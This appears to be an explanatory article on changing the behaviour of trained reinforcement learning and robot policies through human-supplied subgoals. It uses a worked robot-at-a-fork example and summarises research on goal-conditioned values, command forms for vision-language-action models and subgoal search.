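# Changing a trained reinforcement learning policy with subgoals supplied by a person

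## What a trained policy computes and what a subgoal adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher later. This training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns each situation into an action. Researchers have trained policies this way to play Go and Atari video games and to control robots.

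A trained policy pursues the goal defined by its reward, by whatever route earned the most reward in training. People often want it to reach the same goal by another route. For example, someone may want a delivery robot to stop at reception today before going to the office on the third floor. Lee (2022), in *Learning user-defined sub-goals using memory editing in reinforcement learning*, observed that a trained agent's route to its goal is very hard to change, because most research had focused on reaching the final goal faster. One remedy is to let a person specify a subgoal, which is an intermediate state to reach or a subtask to complete on the way to the final goal.

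### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position or the image on a game screen. At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number) and arrives in a new state. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of methods that split long tasks into parts, give the standard definitions of the rest. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards still to come:

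return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Policies are trained to get a high return, so a policy may select an action that gives a poor reward now but leads to better ones later.

Nobody knows the return in advance, so many agents learn to predict it. The value estimate, V(s), is the predicted return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the predicted return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. When an action has a certain outcome, the two fit together simply:

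Q(s, a) = r + γV(next state)

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), as the benefit of taking one action and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. A neural network estimates these three quantities, and the estimates become unreliable under distribution shift, when states or inputs are unlike those in training.

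### The robot at the fork

A robot stands at a fork. The left route reaches the final goal, G, in 6 steps. The right route takes 10 steps and passes through a door, W, after 4. Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the robot can turn round at any point. The value of a state under the best possible policy is then minus the number of steps on the shortest path to G.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *π*0.6* to train robots to fold laundry and make espresso. The reward is −1 per step, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure. Their value network learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success, rescaled to between −1 and 0.

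At the fork, the Q-value of going left is −6 and the Q-value of going right is −8. A Q-value is the expected return from taking one action and then following the policy as usual. One step along the right route, an optimal robot has 9 steps to go if it carries on and 7 if it turns back, so it turns back. Going right therefore takes 1 + 7 = 8 steps, rather than the 10 it would take if the robot stayed on the right route. The value of the fork is −6, so left has an advantage of 0 and right has an advantage of −2.

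| Steps along the right route | Steps to G if the robot carries on | Steps to G if it turns back | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fork) | 10 | 6 (by the left route) | −6 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | −7 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | −7 |
| 4 (door W) | 6 | 10 | −6 |

If a user now says "go through W", the robot takes 10 steps instead of 6, so the instruction adds 4 steps. The advantage of −2 understates this increase because it measures only the effect of one step to the right followed by a retreat.

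The table also shows how long the instruction has to stay in force. If the user pushes the robot one step to the right and then leaves it alone, it walks back to the fork. After two steps, the directions have equal values. From the third step on, the original values lead the robot through the door without further help.

### What "after training" means

Training changes the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Ordinarily the weights then stay fixed while the policy runs, and a policy used this way is called frozen. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual practice for policies that accept goals, in which a user or another program gives the policy a goal or subgoal. Steering a frozen policy means changing what it does through its inputs, action scores,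 sampling or internal activations.

The separation between training and use is a convention, and Bagatella and colleagues themselves train the policy during use. Their method interrupts a run at regular intervals, fine-tunes the policy for a few steps on stored experience relevant to the current state and goal, and later resets the weights. The main argument for leaving the weights unchanged is that collecting data and fine-tuning for every new use is inefficient. Wang (2025) makes this argument in *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions* and proposes treating the frozen policy as a fixed repertoire of skills that users direct while it runs.

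A fixed repertoire limits what steering can do. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) derives this limit for one technique, which adds offsets inside the network while it generates a motion. The offsets shift probability among the motions the policy can already produce, so a motion with zero probability stays at zero. If training had removed the right-hand route entirely, this technique could not bring it back.

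### Subgoals and other kinds of guidance

The instruction "go through W" specifies a state and leaves the actions to the policy. Klissarov and colleagues describe a formal version of this idea, called an option, which has a rule for where a behavior may start, a policy for carrying it out and a rule for when it ends. In the door example, the behavior may start anywhere, takes the robot to W and ends when it arrives, after which G is again the only goal. The ending is part of the instruction because without it the robot might reach W and stay there.

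A demonstration contains much more information than a subgoal. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form, in which a person performs the task and the agent records every state and the action the person took there. A demonstration of the right-hand route would contain ten states and ten actions, and the person giving it would need enough skill to drive the robot. An action command such as "turn right" is at the other extreme and fixes only one action at one moment. An optimal robot at the fork would obey it and then turn round.

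In practice, some commands fall between subgoals and action commands. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained vision-language-action models on commands at several levels of detail. These are large models that map camera images and a text instruction to robot actions. The commands range from subgoals such as "reach for the carrot" to "move left", which is close to an action command. Between them are commands that contain image coordinates, such as an instruction to grasp the object at a given pixel or to move the gripper along a list of pixels.

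Chen and colleagues use these commands in a system with two levels. A high-level policy reads the task and chooses the next subgoal, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. A person who says "go through W" makes one decision in place of the high-level policy.

Rewards and preferences differ from subgoals because they are used for training. A frozen policy has no input for a reward. If the user announces a one-time bonus of 5 for passing through W, the best route now runs through the door (−10 + 5 = −5, against −6 on the left), but the robot still goes left until someone retrains it. To give a preference, a person must watch two existing runs and pick the better one. Others can't tell from the choice alone why the person made it. Someone who picks the run on the right may care about the door or about the smoother floor.

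People can also press buttons to signal approval or disapproval while the agent works. Knox and Stone (2011) argue in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this signal is more like a noisy Q-value than a reward, because the person already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Many of the robot policies in recent steering experiments learned by imitation rather than from rewards. The usual method is behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation, in which a network trains on recorded demonstrations to predict the action the demonstrator took in each state. This training uses no reward, so there is no V or Q unless someone trains a value network separately. The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning, described by Zhang and colleagues, is that small errors lead the policy into states the demonstrations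 never covered, where it makes larger errors.

The difference shows at the fork. Suppose people drive the robot to G ten times, nine times by the left route and once through the door. A policy cloned from these drives goes right one time in ten, however long the detour. Its Q-value for going right is −10, because the demonstrator who went right never turned round. The value of the fork is 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−10) = −6.4, so left has an advantage of +0.4 and right an advantage of −3.6.

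Reinforcement learning would use those advantages to change the proportions. Amin and colleagues cite a standard result for training that seeks reward while staying close to an earlier reference policy:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(A(s, a)/β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. With β = 1, one round of this reweighting at the fork cuts the chance of going right from 10% to about 0.2%.

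Results from one kind of training may therefore not carry over to the other. Imitation keeps a minority route about as frequent as it was in the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning tends to make any route that earns less reward rare, and a user may ask for the door after the policy has almost stopped using it. How often the policy still takes such a route depends on β and on how long training ran. Some policies are trained both ways. The robots of Amin and colleagues started from demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning, which more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs.

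### Three kinds of policy

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an input along with the state and is trained on many goals. Bagatella and colleagues give such a policy a reward of −1 for every step until it comes within a small distance of the goal g, so V(s | g) is minus the expected number of steps to g, apart from discounting. The fork has a value of −4 when W is the goal, and the door has a value of −6 when G is the goal. A user can enter W, wait for the robot to arrive, and then enter G again. The two values add up to −10, which corresponds to the 10 steps of the right-hand route. Lee's agent is also goal-conditioned, since Lee fed the coordinates of subgoals into the network during training.

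A policy with no goal input has learned one task and takes only the state. Its Q-values at the fork, −6 and −8, apply only to G, and it has no input for W. A user can still influence which action it chooses. Knox and Stone tested action biasing, which adds a weighted prediction of human approval to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, without changing the learned values. On two small control problems, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart, it did better than adding the same prediction to the reward. Their agents were still learning, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the effect on a frozen policy.

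A generative policy samples actions from a learned distribution, often by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Each sample is typically a short run of consecutive actions. At the fork, such a policy may be able to produce either route and pick one by chance, and steering changes the probability of each. Amin and colleagues note that policies of the type they use do not readily give the probability of a particular action, so a user cannot simply look up the probability of going right and raise it. Many generative policies also accept text instructions, which makes them goal-conditioned to the extent that their training tied different instructions to different behavior.

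### Four outcomes of an instruction

A policy given an instruction may or may not do what the user asked, and it also may or may not complete the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, counted all four combinations in a toy kitchen, where a robot put a bowl in a microwave or a sink. Their generative policy had learned by imitation from 60 demonstrations of each task. Users watched the robot begin a randomly sampled skill and tried to switch it to another by clicking a point in the camera image or pushing the arm. The column for clicking shows the results for the best sampling method they tried in the kitchen.

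| Outcome | At the fork | No steering | Clicking on a point | Pushing the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed, task succeeded | Passes through W and reaches G | 34% | 55% | 30% |
| Followed, task failed | Passes through W and never reaches G | 4% | 16% | 59% |
| Not followed, task succeeded | Reaches G without passing through W | 56% | 18% | 7% |
| Not followed, task failed | Reaches neither | 6% | 11% | 4% |

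The "following rate" is the share of instructions after which the policy attempts what the user asked, and is the sum of the first two rows. Followed success is the first row alone. Pushing the arm gave the highest following rate, 89%, but the lowest followed success, 30%, because the robot usually failed after switching to the intended skill. Clicking gave a following rate of 71% and a followed success of 55%.

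Readers need the unsteered column as a baseline because the robot did what the user had in mind 38% of the time without steering. A following rate of 40% would therefore have meant that steering made almost no difference.

An ordinary success rate adds the first and third rows together, so it can completely hide a robot's failure to follow a subgoal. By that measure the unsteered robot was the best of the three, at 90%. A robot at the fork that takes one step to the right, turns round and reaches G in 8 steps also counts as a success, though it never went near the door. Similarly, Lee found that when a subgoal required a zigzag or a long way back, an agent trained by reinforcement learning sometimes missed it, moved on to the next one and still reached the target.

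## Choosing what the user specifies and how often

A user could ask the robot at the fork to pass through the door by typing "go through the door", telling the robot to move right, clicking on the door in the camera image, drawing a line through it, or supplying a picture of the view from the doorway. Each command specifies a different part of the behavior and leaves the rest to the policy.

| Form | At the fork | What it settles | What it leaves to the policy |
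|---|---|---|---|
| Named subtask | "Go through the door" | The outcome | Which door, if there are several, and how to reach it |
| Short motion | "Move right" | The direction for now | Where to stop, and what the motion is for |
| Point | A click on the door | The place | The path, and what to do on arrival unless words say so |
| Trace | A line drawn through the door | The path across the image | Distance from the camera, and timing |
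| Picture | The view from the doorway | How the scene should look | The route, and which details of the picture matter |

Chen and colleagues distinguish points from traces, although both consist of pixel coordinates. A trace lists pixels for the robot's gripper to move through, whereas a point marks a relevant place, such as the position of a pot, and the gripper need not pass over that exact pixel. Users can also combine forms, for example by naming a carrot, clicking on it and adding "move left".

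A policy will probably follow subgoals only in the forms used in its training. Lee's agent, for example, takes a subgoal as coordinates, so a person who wanted to send it to a door would first have to look up the door's coordinates.

### From 38,000 labels to nearly 2 million commands

Robot datasets usually describe a whole run in one sentence, such as "put the carrot in the pot". A policy trained on these labels gets little practice with more detailed commands. Chen and colleagues added the other forms, except pictures, without recording any new runs. They used Bridge, a collection of recordings of a small robot arm, and processed it in four steps:

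1. A program converted the arm's movements into phrases such as "move left".
2. Image models found the objects in each scene and tracked them through the video. Another model located the gripper, after training on 100 images that the researchers had marked by hand.
3. Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google, used the label, the movements and the objects to divide each run into subtasks.
4. Gemini then restated each subtask in all the forms, using the coordinates from the second step.

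About 38,000 labels became 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands, roughly five subtasks per label and ten commands per subtask. The researchers then trained a vision-language-action model on them by behavioral cloning. For each video frame, the training program randomly picked one matching command, either the original label, the subtask or one of the restatements, so the policy learned to connect the same movement with many commands.

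Training on detailed instructions works best when short statements of the goal are mixed in. In *FineVLA*'s experiments, training only on detailed instructions raised the success rate by 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points over training only on short statements. The best mixtures had one or two short statements for every detailed instruction.

### The human-operator experiment

To find out how much this policy could do with good commands, Chen and colleagues had a person act as the high-level policy. The operator watched the arm and could interrupt it to type a new command. If the command needed a location, the operator clicked on it in a window showing the current camera image. The arm then resumed work.

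The operator had to wait at least 2 seconds between commands. This rule was meant to make the comparison realistic, because high-level policies usually issue commands less often than low-level policies act. It also kept the operator from controlling the arm directly with frequent small corrections.

Some tasks resembled the training data, while others placed objects in unusual positions, referred to left and right, or used objects whose names never appeared in the data. When the operator could use any form, the arm succeeded in nearly 100% of trials.

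The researchers then restricted the operator to one form at a time:

- Points and traces worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the policy could go to the right object without recognizing its name.
- Motions worked best when the task involved spatial relations such as left and right. They were also the most effective single form overall.
- Named tasks and subtasks never came first on any kind of task, but they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for an object common in the training data.

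Every form did better than giving the arm only the original task label.

The near-perfect result is an upper bound because the arm waited while the operator typed and clicked, which a moving car could not do, and because the operator understood the scene better than an automatic high-level policy would. Still, the weights never changed, so the policy already had the skills for these tasks and needed only the right commands.

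### Why no single form was best

Naming a subtask fails when the policy does not know the word. In one run, a high-level model that could give the arm only named subtasks told it to grasp a screw. The arm picked up an ear of corn. The model told it to let go and try again, and the arm picked up the corn a second time and then a mushroom. The model detected each mistake but had no other way to specify the object.

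Points avoid this problem, but the policy may reach for the wrong object when the scene is cluttered or contains several similar objects. In another run, a point failed to direct the arm to the correct one of two bananas, and the high-level model switched to a motion toward the right side of the table.

Motions did well even though they sound vague, because the policy interprets them according to the scene. If the gripper is empty and the user says "move left", the arm usually moves left and down toward something it can pick up. If it is already holding an object, it may move left and up toward a container. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, in which an empty gripper moving left was usually on its way to grasp something. When two objects lie to the left, the arm may go for either.

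Combining forms can fill these gaps, but the policy may fail to follow a very specific command if it is unlike anything in the training data. Switching between forms is often more useful. Chen and colleagues tested this on multi-step tasks, with Gemini 3.0 as the high-level policy. The arm completed 84% of the steps when Gemini could choose among the forms, and 64% when it could use only named subtasks. Gemini could not use traces in either case because it drew them poorly. The gap was widest for putting a screw on a plate, where the arm completed 80% with a choice of forms and 30% with only named subtasks.

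More precise wording may not be enough to replace a point. In *AgentMem*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on six simulated tasks that require a robot to remember earlier events. A high-level model kept a record of each run and issued subgoals. A low-level policy, trained by imitation, saw only the current camera images and the latest subgoal. The researchers retrained the low-level policy for each form of subgoal and ran 150 trials per task.

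| Form of the subgoal | Average success |
|---|---|
| Named subtask | 22.9% |
| Longer description that identifies the target uniquely | 24.6% |
| Named subtask plus points | 67.0% |

The longer descriptions were specific enough to identify the target, but the low-level policy may not have been able to match them to the image. Points made little difference when the robot had to put colored blocks in order (88% with them, 90% without), because the colors already identified the blocks.

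How much points help also depends on what the person or model giving them knows. If two identical boxes have changed places, pointing helps only if the one pointing remembers which is which. Adding points raised success by 44 percentage points when the high-level model had a record of earlier events, but by only 6 when Hu and colleagues removed that record.

All these robots learned by imitation. Each form would leave the same details unspecified for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but that policy would choose whatever earns the most reward, so the ranking of forms may not apply to it. The method of generating commands also needs varied recordings. Chen and colleagues report that it does not transfer easily to LIBERO, a simulated dataset in which each task is always done in much the same way. If reinforcement learning had narrowed a policy to one route, recordings of that policy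 would probably have the same problem.

### Pictures of the near future

Some subgoals are hard to put into words, such as exactly how a robot should grip a refrigerator handle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model with 5 billion parameters that accepts subgoal images as well as text. The model takes up to three images, each showing what one of the robot's cameras should see in the near future. The front camera's image shows where objects should end up, and the wrist cameras' images show how the grippers should hold them.

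A separate model with 14 billion parameters, called a world model, generates these pictures, so users do not have to make them. It works from the current camera views and a text subtask, such as "open the fridge door", given by a person or a high-level policy. The world model is an existing image generator trained further on robot recordings and videos of people, with the last frames of each subtask as the correct answer. What it learned about objects and words from web images can also make up for gaps in the robot's own training.

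π0.7 trained with subgoal images in a quarter of its examples. Some were real frames, taken either from the end of the subtask or from up to 4 seconds ahead. Others came from the world model, so that the policy would be used to generated images. Training went much faster with pictures, because the policy only had to work out which movements lead from the present view to the future one. In 30% of the examples with pictures, the researchers left out the text subtask, so the policy can also work from pictures without one.

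Ai and colleagues compared the same model with and without generated pictures:

| Test | Effect of adding pictures |
|---|---|
| Short new tasks, such as scooping rice or spinning a desk fan | About the same |
| Unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" | Better |
| Moving food from a microwave to a refrigerator, when the training data showed only the reverse | Critical for success |
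| Folding towels and shirts on a robot with no folding data | Significantly better |
| New kitchen tasks with a person giving step-by-step instructions | Better |

Pictures helped most when the text instruction was unusual or went against patterns in the training data, or when the robot body was unfamiliar. They added little when the policy could already act on the text. But the world model makes the pictures from the same text, so an ambiguous instruction can produce a clear picture of the wrong outcome.

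With pictures, π0.7 completed 85.6% of the shirt-folding task on average and succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with that robot, controlled it remotely and averaged 90.9% task completion and an 80.6% success rate. π0.7's results measure the whole system, not the contribution of the pictures alone.

π0.7 learned by imitation, but some of its training data came from the policies that Amin and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. It performed about as well as those policies on their own tasks, and sometimes faster. Imitating recordings of reinforcement learning policies, with subgoals added as labels, is therefore one way to get much of their skill in a form that users can direct.

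### How often to give a command

One instruction may not be enough for a whole task. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot trying to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given a single instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it a command for each step, such as "open the air fryer".

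The policy's reaction time limits how often new commands are useful. π0.7 plans 50 actions at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before planning again. Most of the robots perform 50 actions per second, so a new command may take up to half a second to take effect. Pictures take longer because the world model needs 1.25 seconds to generate a set of them. The robot keeps moving during that time, and it may have a new text instruction and an old picture. The system generates new pictures whenever the subtask changes, and otherwise every 4 seconds.

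In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the human operator waited at least 2 seconds between commands, Gemini gave a command every 20 actions, and a smaller high-level model trained for the job gave one every 5 actions. The tasks differed between these setups, so the results do not show which interval is best.

How often the user must give a command also depends on the command's form and on how the policy was trained. If "move right" lasts for one step, the user must give it three times at the fork, because the optimal robot continues to the door by itself only from the third step. If the policy was cloned from demonstrations, the user may need to give the command only once, because every demonstrator who started down the right-hand route kept going. If the policy is goal-conditioned, the user can give it W as a subgoal once, and that subgoal stays in force until the robot arrives.

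### A procedure for choosing

The following steps combine these findings. No one has tested them as a whole.

1. **List the forms the policy accepts.** Check which kinds of command it met in training, and try each on a simple task first. Some policies accept text but largely ignore it.

2. **Decide what the policy is most likely to get wrong.** Use a name if the object is familiar and there is only one of it. Use a point if the policy may not know the name or could confuse the object with others. Use a motion for directions, or to move the robot away from something. Use a trace if the path matters, and a picture if the final arrangement or the grip is hard to describe.

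3. **Check what the user can see and knows.** The user needs a current image to give a point or a trace, and the target has to be visible in it. If something is blocking the view, start with a motion or a named subtask that brings the target into view. If the user remembers something the policy cannot see, such as which of two identical boxes holds the parts, a point is a good way to pass that on.

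4. **Start with a simple command.** Add detail only if the command could reasonably mean two things in the current scene. For example, add a point to "move right and grasp" if there are two objects on the right.

5. **Give one command per step of the task.** Move to the next when the robot finishes a step, and interrupt sooner if it heads for the wrong object or place. Allow at least enough time for the policy to react, including the time to generate a picture if it uses one. If a policy trained on rewards keeps returning to its old route, use a subgoal that stays in force until the robot reaches it.

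6. **Change the form if the robot makes no progress.** Chen and colleagues told Gemini to do this whenever it had given the same type of command more than once without progress. Sometimes the next step is correct but the policy still handles it badly. Their arm sometimes picked up an object it had just put down, and a motion away from the object would have been a better command. If every form fails, the policy may lack the skill, and more commands are unlikely to help.

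## Giving a subgoal to a policy trained to take goals

A user can send the robot through the door by giving its goal-conditioned policy W as the goal and later changing the goal back to G. This works if the policy is good at reaching W from where the robot stands and the user switches back at the right moment.

### One value estimate for every goal

An ordinary value function predicts the return for a single task. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed a function V(s, g) that takes a goal as well as a state and generalizes over both. One network can then estimate both V(fork, G) = −6 and V(fork, W) = −4. It can also estimate the value for a place that has never been a goal, though that estimate may be poor.

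Training such a network requires examples of reaching many goals, but at first the robot reaches very few of the goals it aims for. Hindsight relabeling provides more examples by treating the states the robot did reach as if they had been its goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 under the name hindsight experience replay. Suppose the robot sets out for G by the right-hand route and breaks down at the door. The run failed to reach G, but it is a good example of how to reach W in 4 steps. A complete run along that route passes through 11 states, which form 55 pairs of a state and a later state, and each pair can serve as an example.

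Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure for stored runs:

1. Take one recorded step, from state s to the next state s′.
2. Pick a goal g from the data. For two of the policies they tested, g is a later state of the same run half the time, a random state from any run 30% of the time, and s itself 20% of the time.
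3. Set the reward to 0 if g is s itself, and to −1 otherwise.
4. Move V(s, g) toward 0 if g is s itself, and toward −1 + γV(s′, g) otherwise.

Repeating these steps carries the values backward from each goal. Without discounting, V(W, W) settles at 0, the state one step before the door gets −1, and the fork gets −4. Training on random goals lets the network combine runs. If one run went from the fork to W and another from W to G, the network can learn the value of the route from the fork to G even though no single run covered all of it.

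With discounting, a state k steps from the goal has the value −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Opryshko and colleagues invert this formula to turn a value back into a number of steps:

k = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ

With γ = 0.99, a goal 400 steps away has a value of −98.2 and a goal 500 steps away has a value of −99.3. The extra hundred steps change the value by only 1.1, so a small error in the value of a distant goal corresponds to a large error in the estimated number of steps.

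### Lee's user-defined subgoals

Lee used a similar kind of relabeling so that a person could set subgoals after training, whereas hindsight experience replay was meant to make training faster. Lee's agent moved up, down, left and right on a grid from a start to a target.

Lee called the training method memory editing. After some episodes, a program picked an interval, such as 100 steps, and copied the position at step 100 into the preceding 99 steps as their subgoal, with an extra reward. The program edited each episode with a probability of 10%, and also edited those whose total reward was in the top 1% of the last 1,000 episodes. The edited episodes went into a separate memory with its own value network. Too much training on subgoals too early could leave the agent with a poor policy, so Lee raised the probability of such training from 0.1% to 50% over 50,000 episodes.

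In the tests, Lee placed three subgoals on the grid. The program gave the agent the nearest one first, then the next nearest once the agent had reached or passed it. The agent went through most of the subgoals and then reached the target. Lee presents these results mainly as drawings of the agent's paths and does not report how often the agent followed the subgoals, so they show only that the method can work. A plot of action probabilities at the starting point is more direct evidence that the agent used its subgoal input, because the agent was more likely to go left the further left the subgoal lay. In one case the agent had never learned to reach the target during training, but a series of subgoals brought it there or very close.

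A harder test had four small stages, and in each one the agent had to collect a key before going to a door. The agent sometimes ignored a subgoal or ran through a penalty square. Lee suggests that the stages left too little room to change direction, and that the agent may have confused the subgoal with the key and the door. The agent could also reach almost no subgoals outside the places it had visited in training. This limit is likely with relabeling, because every practice goal is a state from a recorded run.

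### How W changes the action at the fork

When the goal changes from G to W, the Q-values at the fork change too:

| Goal | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | −6 | −8 | Left |
| W | −6 | −4 | Right |

Going right toward W takes 4 steps. Going left first takes 6, because the robot takes one step left and then five back through the fork to the door. Left happens to have the same Q-value for both goals, but it is the better action for G and the worse one for W. A policy network does not usually compute these Q-values while it runs. Training has already made it favor the action with the higher Q-value for the goal it receives.

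The user has to choose the subgoal's position with the rest of the trip in mind. Suppose the user picks a point X, one step along the right-hand route, hoping to get the robot started in that direction. The robot reaches X, as instructed. Then G becomes the goal again and the robot turns back, as it does after a one-step push, so the subgoal only adds 2 steps to the trip.

A subgoal therefore has to be at a point from which the shortest path to G follows the user's preferred route. W meets this condition, as does any point at least three steps along the right-hand route. In a building, someone who wants the robot to use the east staircase should pick a landing on it rather than a spot in the corridor leading to it.

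### What a detour costs

Three values are enough to calculate how many steps W adds:

cost = V(fork, G) − [V(fork, W) + V(W, G)] = −6 − (−4 − 6) = 4 steps

For a robot that always takes the shortest route, this cost can never be negative. If d(s, g) is the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g, then for any place w

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This is the triangle inequality. It holds because a trip through w is one way of getting from s to g, so the shortest trip cannot be longer. The two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route, since the subgoal then adds no distance. The distance from s to g may differ from the distance back, for example because of a one-way door. A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but depends on direction is called a quasimetric, and Bagatella and colleagues point out that the values of an optimal goal-conditioned policy have this structure.

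Learned values give only an estimate of how many steps a detour adds, and discounting distorts that estimate. Suppose the direct route takes 400 steps and the detour has two legs of 300 steps each. The detour adds 200 steps, but with γ = 0.99 the raw values give a difference of only 92. The user has to convert each value into steps before adding the two legs together.

Chance can also make a route look too short. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, caution that their method, which learns values from stored runs, may overestimate those values when outcomes are partly random, because it cannot distinguish a good action from good luck. If a door on the way to W is locked half the time, the method may value the route almost as highly as if the door were always unlocked.

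The learned values may break the triangle inequality, so that a detour appears shorter than the direct route. Opryshko and colleagues checked a million random triples of states for each value function and maze they tested. In the value functions of HIQL and of GCIQL, a simpler method, between 0.2% and 5.6% of triples broke the inequality, by an average of about 580 steps. When all three states were close together, violations were more common, at 8% to 13%, but averaged only 1 to 3 steps. The estimate of how many steps a detour adds is therefore much more reliable for short detours than for long ones. A system could use this estimate to warn the user about a subgoal that adds many steps, or to reject the subgoal.

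### Why a nearby subgoal can improve the choice of action

A subgoal may shorten a robot's path to its goal, because real policies make mistakes and usually make more of them when the goal is far away. A robot that acted perfectly would never gain from a subgoal.

Park and colleagues explain this with a robot on a line. The goal is T steps to the right, and the robot can move one step right or left. The correct value of each position is minus its distance from the goal. The learned value also contains a random error with a standard deviation of, say, 10% of that distance. To choose a direction, the robot compares the values of the two adjacent positions, which are T − 1 and T + 1 steps from the goal.

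The correct values always differ by 2. The errors in the two estimates have standard deviations of 0.1(T − 1) and 0.1(T + 1). If they are independent, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √((T − 1)² + (T + 1)²) = 0.1 × √(2(T² + 1))

The robot goes the wrong way when this error is large enough to cancel the correct difference of 2. For normally distributed errors, the probability is

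P(wrong way) = Φ(−2 / (0.1 × √(2(T² + 1))))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Distance to the goal | Correct difference | Standard deviation of its error | Ratio | Chance of going the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 7.07 | 0.283 | Φ(−0.283) = 39% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.72 | 2.77 | Φ(−2.77) = 0.3% |

A correct subgoal 5 steps ahead thus cuts the error rate from 39% to 0.3%, because the network's estimation error is about ten times smaller while the right direction is still better by 2 steps. Errors in a frozen network also do not average out over time. A robot that turns the wrong way at one position will do so every time it returns there, and may go back and forth between two positions forever.

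HIQL uses the same learned values to choose both the subgoal and the action. Its high-level policy chooses the subgoal by comparing places several steps away, and its low-level policy picks the action that leads there. On the line, places 5 steps to either side differ by 10 in value, so they are easier to tell apart than neighboring positions. With the goal 50 steps away, the high-level policy picks the wrong side about 8% of the time.

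When a person picks the subgoal, the person's error rate replaces that 8%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the same line with subgoals from a separate generator, and their result applies equally to a person. Let ε be the chance that the subgoal lies on the wrong side, and p the chance that the robot moves away from its subgoal. The robot then moves away from the final goal with probability

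(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.3%, if a person picks the wrong side 5% of the time, the robot's error rate is 5.3%. If the person is wrong a third of the time, the error rate is 33%, still lower than the 39% with no subgoal.

The model probably exaggerates the benefit because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, errors may not be independent when a smooth network estimates the values. Neighboring positions then have similar errors, which largely cancel when the robot compares the positions. But they found that value errors grew with distance in a set of computer-generated mazes. In mazes the policies had not seen before, with goals at least 50 steps away, HIQL chose the correct action 59.9% of the time and a single-level policy 47.5%.

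Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, found a second reason why nearby goals are easier. They trained a single-level policy to reach distant goals, using subgoals only during training to get clearer advantages. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, this raised success from 16% to 55%, but HIQL reached 90%. They attribute much of the remaining gap to the training data. Nearby goals give the policy better examples, because a recorded run usually contains good actions for reaching the places it arrived at a few steps later, but few that are good for reaching a distant goal.

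The quality of the subgoals then becomes the main limit. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, kept HIQL's low-level policy fixed and replaced its high-level policy with a program that used a map of the maze to supply the center of the next cell on the shortest path. Across eight difficult maze tasks, success rose to around 90%, from less than 20% on many of them. They traced the poor subgoals to the learned values of distant goals. These values were accurate near the goal, but beyond a certain distance they no longer rose steadily along the best route, so a step toward the goal could lower the estimated value. A person with a map could avoid this problem, as the program did.

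### Subgoals chosen by a search

Opryshko and colleagues tested how much subgoals alone can do for a frozen policy. Their method, Test-Time Graph Search, chooses the subgoals by computer:

1. Sample 4,000 states from the training data, which is 0.4% of a typical dataset in their tests.
2. Use the policy's own value function to estimate the number of steps between every pair of these states.
3. Find the cheapest chain of states from the start to the goal with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding routes through a network.
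4. At each time step, give the policy the farthest state ahead on the chain that appears to be within T steps. Give it the final goal once that is within T steps.

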